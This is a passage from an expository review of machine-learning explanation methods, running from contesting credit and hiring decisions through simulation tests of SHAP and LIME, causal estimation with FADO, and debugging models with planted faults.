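| Somewhere contestability | Someone with similar features gets the wrong decision | A counterfactual or anchor that clashes with a correct intuition |
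| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar features | A LIME score that clashes with a correct intuition |

Only the first two levels justify a reversal, and the paper's theorems place all three kinds of explanation below them.

Counterfactuals can clash with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found that it refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. If the two requests deserve the same decision, exactly one of the model's decisions is wrong. This argument proves the first theorem, but it doesn't show which decision is wrong.

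A small invented model shows how the wrong one can be the other person's. Applicants have a single feature x between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment is equal to x, and the threshold is 50%. The model's estimate is 2x for values below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest. Take an applicant at 0.2 and someone similar at 0.26:

| | True probability of repayment | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
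|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Similar person | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant is right that the model treats two nearly identical people differently. But the mistake was approving the other person's loan, and to be consistent the lender would have to refuse both.

The intuition that similar people should get similar decisions also has exceptions. A lender can rightly refuse someone aged 17 and approve someone aged 18. Any threshold creates such exceptions. A lender that knew every applicant's exact risk and set a limit of 20% would refuse an applicant at 20.1% and approve one at 19.9%. Software that generates counterfactuals searches for the nearest case on the other side of the threshold, so it will find pairs like this even if the model makes no mistakes.

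LIME can clash with the intuition that a feature should push the decision in a particular direction. The German applicant's LIME explanation gave a positive weight to the size of the loan, as if asking for more money made someone a safer borrower. LIME fits a straight-line formula to the model, so a wrong sign might only mean that the formula fits badly. The second theorem therefore requires the formula's mean squared error to be smaller than the variance that the feature contributes to it:

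E[(g − p̂)²] < Var(wₖxₖ)

Here g is LIME's formula and wₖ is the weight of feature k. If the true probability never falls as the feature rises, an accurate model's estimates cannot fall either. A falling line can fit such estimates no better than the best flat line, whose error is exactly the variance on the right. If a falling line has a smaller error than that, some of the model's estimates near the applicant are wrong.

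However, wrong estimates do not always lead to wrong decisions. In the invented model, the estimate falls as x rises above 0.5, although the true probability rises. For someone at 0.6, LIME would accurately report that the estimate is falling. Even so, the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

The third theorem concerns anchors, which can clash with the intuition that certain facts are enough to justify a decision. Suppose people with large savings always deserve a loan, and an anchor leads to refusal with a precision of 95%, so that up to 5% of the nearby cases it covers may be approved. If more than 5% of all nearby cases have large savings and also satisfy the anchor, they cannot all be approved, so at least one is wrongly refused.

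The paper's counterexample for anchors uses a person whom the intuitive rule does not cover. If a correct rule does cover the applicant, the refusal is wrong, but the applicant doesn't need the anchor to show this because the rule already contradicts the refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues call these clashes a very weak signal, since most models make errors somewhere. The German example partly supports them, because the decision tree was right for 68% of the applicants in the test data, while approving everyone would have been right for 70%. A model this poor will produce plenty of clashes. Still, if an applicant can show that one of just two decisions must be wrong, there is good reason to review both.

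### Evidence that can overturn a decision

What would justify a reversal, then? Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence: wrong feature values, overruling evidence and predictive multiplicity.

Wrong feature values are the most straightforward errors to challenge. In the earlier example, the phone company mistakenly reported a bill as late. Once the applicant sees that record in the explanation, they can use a bank statement to prove that the payment arrived on time. The lender corrects the file and runs the model again. The estimated risk falls to 7.4%, so the lender's own rule requires it to approve the loan.

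The theorem behind this assumes that the model makes the correct decision for whatever features it receives. Under that assumption, if the model decides differently on the true features than on the recorded ones, the original decision was epistemically incorrect. The assumption is strong, but a lender that keeps using the model can hardly dispute it.

The applicant also doesn't have to show that late bills cause defaults. If hidden hardship is the real cause, paying a bill on time doesn't reduce the risk of default, but it is still a sign that the risk is low. The lender bases its decision on such signs, so an applicant can insist that it read them correctly.

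The explanation only saved the applicant a search for the error. The bank statement showed that the file was wrong, and the second run of the model showed that correcting it changed the estimate. Some corrections change nothing. If the file had wrongly shown a late electricity bill, which the model ignores, correcting it would have left the estimate at 35%. Applicants therefore need to see their file and find out what the model would do with a corrected one. They often know only the details they entered themselves, but a lender may also hold duplicate entries, an out-of-date employment status or the court record of somebody with the same name.

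A refusal can be wrong even when the file is correct, because the model considers only a few facts about each person. Overruling evidence is a further fact that would change the decision. In the paper's example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and the student produces early drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. Similarly, a loan applicant whose phone bill really was late might show that the only reason was an expired bank card and that their health and income are steady. In the figures given earlier, 80 people have a late bill without being in hardship, and 4 of them default, so the applicant's risk is 5% and the lender should approve the loan.

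Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of challenge with a theorem. It states that, if the models are as accurate as their features allow, additional evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. But the proof works only for a threshold of 50%, and the lender's own figures for 1,000 applicants break the rule:

| What the lender knows | Refused, but would have repaid | Approved, but default | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions if each default counts four times |
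|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 140 | 140 | 560 |
| Phone bills | 156 | 56 | 212 | 380 |
| Phone bills and hardship | 100 | 40 | 140 | 260 |

A lender that knew nothing about its applicants would approve them all, because their average risk of 14% is below its limit of 20%. When it starts to look at phone bills, the number of wrong decisions rises from 140 to 212. However, a 20% limit implies that a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good customer. When mistakes are weighted this way, their total cost falls with each addition to what the lender knows. The argument for hearing more evidence therefore holds for the cost of mistakes, but not for their number.

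Overruling evidence is difficult to use in practice. The lender has no data on hardship, so it doesn't know that the applicant's risk is 5%. The applicant has to argue that the evidence matters enough to change the decision, which usually leads to a negotiation. Some mistakes also can't be corrected by any evidence. For example, someone whose circumstances all point to default may win the lottery and repay.

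### Disagreement among equally good models

Predictive multiplicity is the most debatable of the three. Suppose a lender trains its model 100 times on the same data and varies only arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. For one applicant, 30 of the models approve and 70 refuse. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

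P(wrong decision) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

where the probabilities refer to the random choice of a model. The bound can never exceed 50%.

It is tempting to tell a refused applicant that the refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, but that doesn't follow. Imagine 100 applicants who all have this split of 70 to 30. The lender ought to refuse 90 of them and approve 10, and it picks a model at random for each. On average, the decisions come out as follows:

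| | Lender refuses | Lender approves |
|---|---|---|
| Ought to refuse (90) | 63 | 27 |
| Ought to approve (10) | 7 | 3 |

In total, 34 decisions are wrong, which agrees with the bound, but only 7 of the 70 refusals (10%) are wrong. The other 27 mistakes are loans to people who should have been refused, and those people have no reason to complain.

For a single applicant, the split between models does not show whether the refusal was correct. It does show that luck played a part, since another run of the same procedure could have led to a loan. The applicant may find that unfair, but it is not evidence that approval was the correct decision. The lender could point out that most of its models gave the same result.

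The spread of the estimates also matters. If all 100 models' risk estimates fall between 19% and 21%, the applicant is a borderline case, and further training won't help. If they range from 5% to 60%, the lender knows very little about this applicant and has good reason to ask for more information.

But agreement among the models proves little. Any accurate model that uses only the phone bill will estimate a 35% risk for someone with a late bill, so all 100 would refuse and the bound would be zero. They would also all refuse if the late bill were an error, which the theorem rules out by assuming that the records are correct.

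Freiesleben and colleagues hold that multiplicity can be enough to overturn a decision if the lender has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. The bound supports only the weaker conclusion that somebody should look at the case again.

### From a review to a reversal

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to begin a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard, which allows weaker evidence. An explanation that proves only an error somewhere nearby could meet that standard, and so could a 70–30 split. They are still pessimistic about counterfactual explanations, because the one an applicant receives may be unrelated to what went wrong. How much a counterfactual can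 reveal depends on the type of fault.

Counterfactuals are most powerful for challenging discrimination. If an employer's model would have given a rejected applicant an interview had they been white, the applicant may need no other evidence. This kind of challenge can succeed even if the model's prediction is accurate. Fairness researchers already discuss such ethical grounds widely, so Freiesleben and colleagues leave them out of their framework. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, however, that epistemic correctness is a problematic standard if the data reflect past discrimination.

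But the counterfactual is often only one part of the case. Kyle Behm, an applicant for low-skill service jobs with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a discrimination lawsuit over employers' use of personality tests. He needed the counterfactual that a better test score would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his previous jobs helped with the second point. Another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might have no such reports.

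Discrimination can also depend on a combination of features. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race were changed to white or only her sex to male, but accept her if both were changed. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. With ten yes-or-no features that an employer is forbidden to use, there are 1,023 combinations to test. If the model uses postcodes instead of race, changing the applicant's race in the file won't change the decision, even in a city where postcode indicates race.

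A single counterfactual shows little about how a model treats a whole group. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias. Similar results for every group, in turn, do not rule out discrimination against one person.

The second type of fault is a failure to generalise, in which a pattern that holds for most people does not hold for the person being assessed. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan called Yaojun, whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not be classified as high-risk if he were not vegan. That makes sense for most vegans, whose diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual shows which pattern the model relied on, so he can argue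 that it doesn't apply to him.

To make that reply, Yaojun has to know about iron, anaemia and his own disorder, which is a lot to ask of a patient. The reply also might not get the result reversed. Thalassemia can cause anaemia and fatigue, so he may still be at high risk for a different reason. He has refuted the model's grounds but not its prediction. That is enough for a review, but the hospital would need to know more before it changed the result.

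Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. In another example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded ratio of debt to income is too high. The recorded ratio could be wrong because of a typing error, old data or a wrong formula. If the bank told her the ratio at which it would have approved the mortgage, she could work out that her actual ratio was already lower. But the bank might instead give her a counterfactual about something else, such as her savings. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

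This is good advice for a short file, but when there are tens of thousands of entries, Wachter and colleagues are right that the applicant needs to know where to look. The two proposals work best together, because a reason is hard to check without the file. An applicant told only that she has an "insufficient credit history" (an example from *Beyond Explanation*, 2026) cannot verify the assessment or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

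### Letting the applicant ask the questions

Huang and Grote propose solving the problem of irrelevant counterfactuals by letting decision subjects choose their own. Each person would get a limited number of queries to the model. Behm could ask what would have happened if he had scored better on the test, and then if he had been of another race. The refused borrower could ask about an on-time phone bill and learn in one query that the correction was worth pursuing.

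The number of queries has to be limited because anyone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. People therefore need to choose their questions well. They could start with the most plausible suspicion or spread the queries over different subjects, such as finances and demographics. Many people would not know what to ask. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised that it mattered for the personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers who know the model, the law and earlier challenges, much as a doctor knows which questions to ask a patient with unexplained headaches.

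Querying a model can also mislead people about how it works. Credit Karma, a consumer finance website, lets people see how actions such as opening a new credit card would change their credit score. Selbst and Barocas warn that users of such tools may try a few changes and settle on the simplest rule that fits, although a complex model may treat other cases quite differently. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to understand the whole model, but it matters less to an applicant challenging a decision, who needs the answer for one corrected file.

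The queries also have to go to the model that made the decision, which the lender may since have replaced. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies either compute counterfactuals at the time of the decision or keep a copy of the model. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) makes the more general point that nobody can contest a rule or input that the decision-maker never recorded.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

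*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts challenges to a decision with cooperative situations such as debugging, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation. A lender that expects a challenge would prefer an explanation that gives the applicant nothing to object to.

A company whose decision is challenged can usually find an explanation that suits it without lying. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same prediction by the same model, which used 12 features. SHAP gave a large score to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals gave its largest score to the ninth. The company can also change the explanation by varying a method's settings or the reference data. The researchers argue that for a complicated model, there is no unique true reason to check the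 company's choice against.

The phone and electricity bills from the previous section show how this could harm an applicant. If the two bills are always both late or both on time, the lender can report a score of +21 for the phone bill alone or +10.5 for each bill, and both versions are correct Shapley values. But an applicant who receives the second version might spend weeks proving that the electricity bill was on time, and then learn that the model never used it.

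Counterfactual explanations leave the decision-maker just as much choice. Huang and Grote use Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's (2025) term "explanation hacking" for selecting the explanations that suit the decision-maker. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this is not enough for a challenge. A lack of experience may be the main reason an applicant was rejected, but if the applicant would have succeeded with a different race and everything else the same, that should also be grounds for a challenge. When applicants choose the queries themselves, the company can't leave out the question about race.

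Companies can go further and deliberately make explanations misleading. An outside examiner could test for this, but Bordt and colleagues doubt that it would be worth the effort, because an examiner with enough access to check the explanations could examine the decisions directly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuitable wherever the two sides have opposing interests. A society unwilling to leave any discretion to companies would have to forbid opaque models in such cases.

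Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, also prefer transparent models and call post hoc explanations "fool's gold". They accept that a transparent model may be less accurate and argue that policymakers should face this trade-off openly. With a transparent model, the lender could not choose between competing explanations of a decision, but it would still have chosen the model, perhaps over many equally accurate ones that would have treated the applicant differently.

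The three kinds of evidence differ in how well they withstand a conflict of interest. Applicants can obtain a bank statement or a doctor's letter without the lender's help. Predictive multiplicity is much easier to manipulate, because the lender trains the models and could report only a set that agrees. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the models at random and without regard to the applicant, but someone independent would have to check that the lender had done so. Their framework assumes that lenders want to make decisions that are correct by their own standards. They leave open who should provide the evidence, and who should mediate, when lenders don't want this.

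### Do explanations hold machines to a higher standard than people?

Critics of a right to explanation object that it creates a double standard, because nobody expects a human loan officer to list every change that would have led to a different decision, or to answer a series of hypothetical questions about it. They also argue that companies would have to pay for case workers and risk exposing trade secrets. Finally, they warn that applicants who learned how a model works could game it, which is easier for people who are already well off.

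Huang and Grote reply by examining the critics' alternatives. Some critics would have independent institutions certify that models are safe, others would study how models affect society, and others would abandon the right to explanation. Each of these options leaves individuals with no way to act on a decision about themselves. This is a good reason to keep some form of challenge, but it doesn't determine how much money and secrecy companies should give up for it. Huang and Grote leave that question for later work.

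A second reply is that a biased automated system can affect far more people than a prejudiced admissions officer. Bordt and colleagues report the European Commission's worry about a hidden bias in a system that decides tens of thousands of university admissions.

The standard for people is also probably not so low. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, notes that most research on explanations treats them as a way to assess whether a decision is justified. *Record Sufficiency* distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. People expect justifications from each other. They expect a loan officer to correct a false record, and a professor to look at a student's drafts before deciding the student cheated. A model with a fixed list of features cannot consider the drafts, so a right to submit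 further evidence only restores what people already expect from a human decision-maker.

Requiring query access holds machines to a stricter standard than people, but the standard is also easier for machines to meet. A lender can run its model on a corrected file in seconds, whereas a loan officer cannot forget the original file and decide again as if the phone bill had never been late.

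## Simulations: how often explanations match a known truth

Theory shows that an explanation can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the world, but not how often this happens. Researchers can rarely measure the frequency from real records, because nobody knows the true effect of each feature. They therefore generate artificial data from a formula they chose, train a model on the data and compare the model's explanations with the formula. Sometimes they can instead intervene on a real system and measure what changes.

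These tests matter because many people treat explanations as findings about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% of the papers presented the scores as facts about the data, not just about the model. For example, some papers used SHAP scores as evidence of which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests. Among the 56 papers from leading journals, the share was 16.1%. The sample was not random, and the reviewers counted claims that a feature is associated with an outcome as well as claims that it causes the outcome. Claims of association are easier to defend, but researchers can check them directly in the data, without a model.

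### A test on 81 artificial data sets

Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations recover the direction of each feature's effect and the feature's importance relative to the others.

To measure direction, they moved one feature of a case up or down in steps and held the others fixed. The direction score is the share of steps on which the feature's SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. For LIME, they used the sign of the coefficient.

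To measure strength, they ranked the features by their average absolute score. They compared this ranking with the one they got by applying the same method to the true formula. The strength score is the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. If the most important of ten features drops to last place and the other nine each move up by one, Σ d² is 81 + 9 = 90 and the score is 0.45.

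Each data set had 5,000 cases with a yes-or-no outcome. The formula added up the features, some of their squares and some products of pairs, all with random coefficients. The researchers varied four things, with three settings each, which gave 81 data sets:

- the number of features (10, 20 or 30)
- the number of squared terms (0, 5 or 10)
- the number of products (0, 5 or 10)
- the correlation between one pair of features (0, 0.5 or 1)

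For each data set, the researchers trained many types of model and explained the best one. The models had every feature in the formula, and no feature was a consequence of the outcome, so no problem like the lender's hidden hardship could arise. This made the test easier than most real problems.

On average the explanations did well, and SHAP did better than LIME. But on the worst data sets, SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5, almost as low as in the example with ten features. LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Someone with a single real data set has no formula to compare the explanations with, so they cannot tell directly whether theirs is one of the bad cases.

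### Why an accurate model can have a misleading explanation

Explanations match the known truth better when the model is more accurate. Wang and colleagues trained models with accuracies between 70% and 90% on each data set, and SHAP's direction score rose by about 0.10 with every extra 5 points of accuracy. A model that predicts badly has missed part of the formula, so even a perfect description of the model would be wrong about the formula.

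The researchers conclude that high accuracy is necessary, but what counts as high depends on how predictable the outcome is. In a separate example about app downloads, their model reached only 72% accuracy, mainly because they had added a lot of random noise. With less noise, similar models reached at least 98%.

Even an accurate model's explanation may not match the true formula, because equally accurate models can rely on different features, as some of the FICO credit models described earlier did. The researchers took the ten best models for each data set, all within 3 percentage points of one another. In one data set with 20 features, the same feature ranked first by one model's SHAP scores and eleventh by another's, so at least one of these rankings must be wrong about the formula. Disagreement this large was unusual. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about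 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20.

The same problem occurs with real data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings for pairs of models that made the same predictions, using 24 data sets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Models of the same type usually agreed, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the average, so the score cannot depend on any other feature. If an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree-based model can represent the combination, but a linear model has to approximate it by spreading weight over education, experience and anything correlated with them.

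*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared neural networks of the same type that assigned the same image to the same class but differed in the random choices made during training. Even so, their attributions often differed markedly. Neither this study nor Thackshanaramana's had a known true ranking to compare with, so both measured disagreement rather than error.

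In Wang and colleagues' simulations, correlation between features did the most to keep explanations from matching the truth. At the highest setting, one feature is an exact copy of another. Suppose the true coefficients are 0.8 for the original and −0.3 for the copy. Because the two always have the same value, only the sum of their coefficients, 0.5, can be estimated from the data. A model that gives 0.5 to the original and nothing to the copy predicts just as well as one that gives 0.25 to each. No method could discover from the data that the copy lowers the outcome. With a correlation of 0.5, the two features sometimes differ, so the data provide some evidence about each feature's effect, but less than if the features were independent.

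*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that if two features are correlated and training involves random choices, some of the possible models will rank the first feature above the second and others will rank it below. The exceptions are training methods that always produce the same model or have a built-in preference for certain features.

The simulations may exaggerate the effect of correlation, because a third of the data sets contained an exact copy of a feature. But they may also understate it, because each data set had at most one correlated pair, whereas many features in a real credit file are correlated.

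### Agreement between models as a warning sign

Since equally accurate models sometimes disagree, Wang and colleagues asked whether their disagreement could reveal which explanations to distrust. They measured how often the ten models for each data set made the same predictions, and how similar their feature rankings were. They then correlated both measures with the direction and strength scores:

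| Method | What the models agree on | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with strength score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature rankings | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME | Feature rankings | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

If the models rank features differently, a researcher should not trust any one model's ranking. Agreement among models is much less informative about the direction of effects. A researcher can learn almost nothing from the models' predictions about whether the ranking is right, which fits Thackshanaramana's finding that models can make the same predictions but have different explanations.

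Averaging the explanations of all ten models did not solve the problem. Averaging improved SHAP's direction scores according to the paper's main text, but made them significantly worse according to its appendix. Some data sets still had very poor scores after averaging.

Agreement among models also can't rule out a confounder. Every accurate model of the lender's data gives a late phone bill +21 points, although paying late has no effect on default.

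### FADO: training a network to estimate causal effects

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, built simulations that include confounders, chains of causes and consequences of the outcome. They used them to test SHAP and to train an alternative, FADO. This neural network takes in a whole table of data and estimates how much intervening on each feature would change the outcome, rather than explaining a model's predictions.

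The researchers trained it on about 1.2 million artificial tables. They generated each table from its own set of causal equations, so they could calculate the true effect of every feature:

τ = (E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]) / σ

Features are measured in standard deviations from their average, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome Y. An effect of 0.5 therefore means that moving the feature from one standard deviation below average to one above raises the outcome by half a standard deviation. FADO was trained to predict these effects from the table alone. The equations came from 11 families, including ones with linear relationships, curves or hidden confounders.

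Flaxman and colleagues then tested it on five simple causal structures, with 50 versions of each. The average results were:

| Role of the feature | True effect | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Shares a recorded common cause with the outcome | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| First link in a chain of causes | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Consequence of the outcome | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
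| Common effect of the outcome and another feature | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SHAP gave the same score to a direct cause and to a consequence. It gave almost no score to the first cause in a chain, much like the season in the bicycle example. It handled the confounder well, but only because the confounder was in the table, unlike the hidden hardship in the lender example. FADO gave about zero to all three features with no effect, but it estimated the real effects at roughly half their true size or a little more.

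The researchers also ran a larger test with eight kinds of randomly generated causal structure. SHAP scores had correlations of 0.34 to 0.64 with the true effects. The plain correlation between each feature and the outcome did at least as well as SHAP on all eight. FADO's estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects, but the conditions were favourable to FADO because the test tables resembled the ones it was trained on.

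### FADO on real data

FADO did much worse on a real marketing experiment. A retailer had randomly chosen which customers received an email about men's merchandise and recorded who then visited its website, so the email's true effect is known to be +0.22 on FADO's scale. Flaxman and colleagues added several misleading columns to the data. One was a "leak", a slightly noisy copy of the outcome. Another was a proxy correlated with receiving the email, and three contained random numbers. The data given to FADO did not identify which column was the email.

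| Column | True effect | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0 | 3.67 | +1.03 |
| Email | +0.22 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Proxy for the email | 0 | 0.07 | +0.16 |
| Random numbers (three columns) | 0 | 0.07 to 0.09 | −0.02 |

SHAP ranked the leak first by a wide margin. This ranking correctly described the model, which relied almost entirely on the leak, and would help a developer find the fault. But the ranking was useless as a guide to what makes customers visit the website. FADO made the same mistake about the leak, missed the email's effect and credited some of it to the proxy. It recognised only the random numbers as having no effect.

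FADO also performed poorly on a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which researchers can set each light source and measure the result. It estimated a larger effect for a passive infrared sensor (0.92, when the true effect was 0) than for the blue light (0.66, when the true effect was 1.70).

FADO did better on 124 randomised trials without added columns, where its estimates of the treatment effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. But these trials assigned treatment at random, so comparing treated and untreated people gives the measured effect. The only added difficulty for FADO was that the data did not identify which column was the treatment.

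### Why FADO's answers depend on its training

Better training might remove some of these errors, but it cannot remove others. Flaxman and colleagues give an example with two variables, X and Y, that both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6. The data look the same whether X causes Y, in which case the effect of X is 1.2, or Y causes X, in which case it is 0.

FADO's training penalises squared errors, so its best answer is the average of the possible effects, weighted by how common each was in training. If both cases were equally common, the answer is 0.6, which is wrong in both. If X caused Y in three quarters of the training tables, the answer rises to 0.9 for the same new data, and collecting more data doesn't correct either answer.

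The lender has the same problem. A late bill raises the risk of default by 27.6 points in one of the two worlds described earlier and has no effect on it in the other. An ideal network trained equally often on both would output the average, 13.8 points.

Data alone can sometimes reveal the direction of cause and effect. If the relationship is linear and the random influences do not follow a bell curve, a fitted line's errors are independent of the variable it predicts from only when that variable is the cause. This helps to explain why FADO did well on many of the simulated tables. Hidden confounders make the task harder. On one family of tables that had them, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the truth, compared with 0.94 for do-Shapley values, for which the researchers supplied the true causal model.

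FADO therefore still needs causal assumptions, but they are in its training tables, where a user is less likely to notice them than in a causal graph. Its measure of uncertainty offers some protection, because features with more uncertain estimates tended to have larger errors. But intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only 39% to 82% of the time, depending on the kind of data.

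### Intervening inside a language model

Researchers can also intervene on a language model's internal workings. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is an internal feature that ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept.

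The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to classify film reviews as positive or negative from these internal features. They scored 116 features by their importance to the probe, using three attribution methods: SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler method based on the model's slope at a single point. Then they increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

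The three methods' rankings agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but only weakly with the size of the measured effects (0.20 to 0.28). None of the methods predicted the direction of the effects better than chance.

*XALIGN* (2026) takes a more optimistic view of agreement between methods. It found similar patterns when it applied two versions of SHAP and LIME to a model of German credit data. It treats this agreement as evidence that the explanation does not merely reflect the choice of method, though not as proof that the pattern is correct or causal. Xie and Al-Moubayed's results do not refute this limited claim, but they show that little may follow from it, because methods based on similar calculations can agree for that reason alone.

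The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the attribution methods, because they explained the probe, while the researchers measured effects on GPT-2. The attribution scores could describe the probe perfectly and still fail to match those effects. Similarly, an accurate explanation of the lender's model could be wrong about its borrowers.

In a second test, the researchers edited the text so that they knew what had changed. They either added a short clause containing a positive or negative word, or deleted the only such word in a sentence. SHAP scored a feature whose activity had changed above one whose activity had not 79% of the time after an insertion, but only 52% of the time after a deletion. Guessing would give 50%. Deletions did have an effect, since they usually moved GPT-2's word preference in the expected direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that the effect was spread over many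 features, each of which changed too little to detect. They tested only one layer of one model on one task, so other models may behave differently.

### What simulations cannot show

None of these studies can show how often explanations are right in general. Wang and colleagues' results depend on the 81 data sets they chose, and nobody knows how many real data sets resemble them. Scores would probably have been worse in a simulation with more correlated features and better in one without exact copies. Simulations can show that a method fails under certain conditions, but researchers still have to find out whether those conditions hold in their own data.

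The results also depend on what the researchers count as the truth. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, show that "importance" has several reasonable definitions. In their example, the outcome is the product of two independent features, Z and W, plus noise. A third feature, Q, is an imperfect copy of Z and is not in the formula. If Q captures 60% of the variation in Z, the three features' shares of the predictable variation in the outcome are:

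| Definition of importance | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the feature predicts alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| What it adds when the other two are known | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Shapley value | 30% | 60% | 10% |

Q's 10% is valid as a measure of predictive value, because Q helps to predict the outcome when W is known and Z is not. It would be wrong only if read as the effect of changing Q. A simulation that scores methods by causal effects will therefore penalize them for correct results about prediction.

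Wang and colleagues themselves argue that an attribution method doesn't have to be right every time to be useful for suggesting hypotheses. They cite Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might matter to restaurant survival, then estimated the effects with a method designed for causal questions. They also cite Senoner and others, who used SHAP to study how production settings affect quality in semiconductor manufacturing, then tested their conclusions in practice.

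The high average scores in the simulations support this use, at least where the model is accurate and the data include the main common causes. Follow-up tests can rule out false leads, but they can't recover a real cause that is missing from the list. SHAP gave the first link in a causal chain a score of 0.08. It ranked the marketing email third, but with a score of only 0.09, about the same as a column of random numbers. A researcher who tested only features with high scores would have missed both, so the list of hypotheses should also include features that experts have other reasons to suspect.

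## Debugging: planted faults and faults found in real systems

Debugging a model requires less from an explanation than finding out what causes an outcome. The explanation only has to point to a possible fault that a further test can confirm, as SHAP's ranking did with the leaked column in the marketing experiment.

A developer can usually test a suspected fault quickly by changing an input, running the model again and checking whether the output changes. The test concerns only the model, so the developer does not need to know what causes default or disease. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer loses a few minutes. An explanation that leaves out the real fault is more serious, because the faulty model may then go into use.

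### The debugging loop

Suppose the lender adds a debt collector's records to its training data. Everyone in these records has defaulted, and the collector writes phone numbers with a country code, which the lender does not. A model trained on the combined records can predict default partly from the way a phone number is written. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, or a spurious correlation, because it predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. The developer could find and remove it in five steps:

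1. Compute SHAP scores for a few hundred refusals. The country code is near the top.
2. Form a hypothesis: the model treats the code as a sign of default because the collector's records contain it.
3. Test the hypothesis on changed inputs. The developer takes 500 applications that the model approves, adds a country code to each and runs the model again. It now refuses 450 of them. New data provide a second test, since accuracy should fall on applications where the code has nothing to do with default.
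4. Repair the fault by writing all phone numbers in one format and retraining the model.
5. Repeat the tests and compute new explanations. The retrained model may have switched to another trace of the collector's records, such as the format of the dates.

The third step shows that the model relies on the country code, but not that this is a fault. The developer knows it is a fault only because the way people write phone numbers has no bearing on whether they repay. In medicine, that judgement may require a doctor.

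### Four planted faults

Researchers test explanations by planting a fault and checking whether the explanations reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and compared feature attribution methods. For images, these methods produce heat maps that highlight the highest-scoring pixels.

| Planted fault | How the researchers planted it | What the heat maps showed |
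|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest | The background stood out |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | Almost the same map whether an image's label was right or wrong |
| Lost weights | Replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the top | For several methods, hardly any change |
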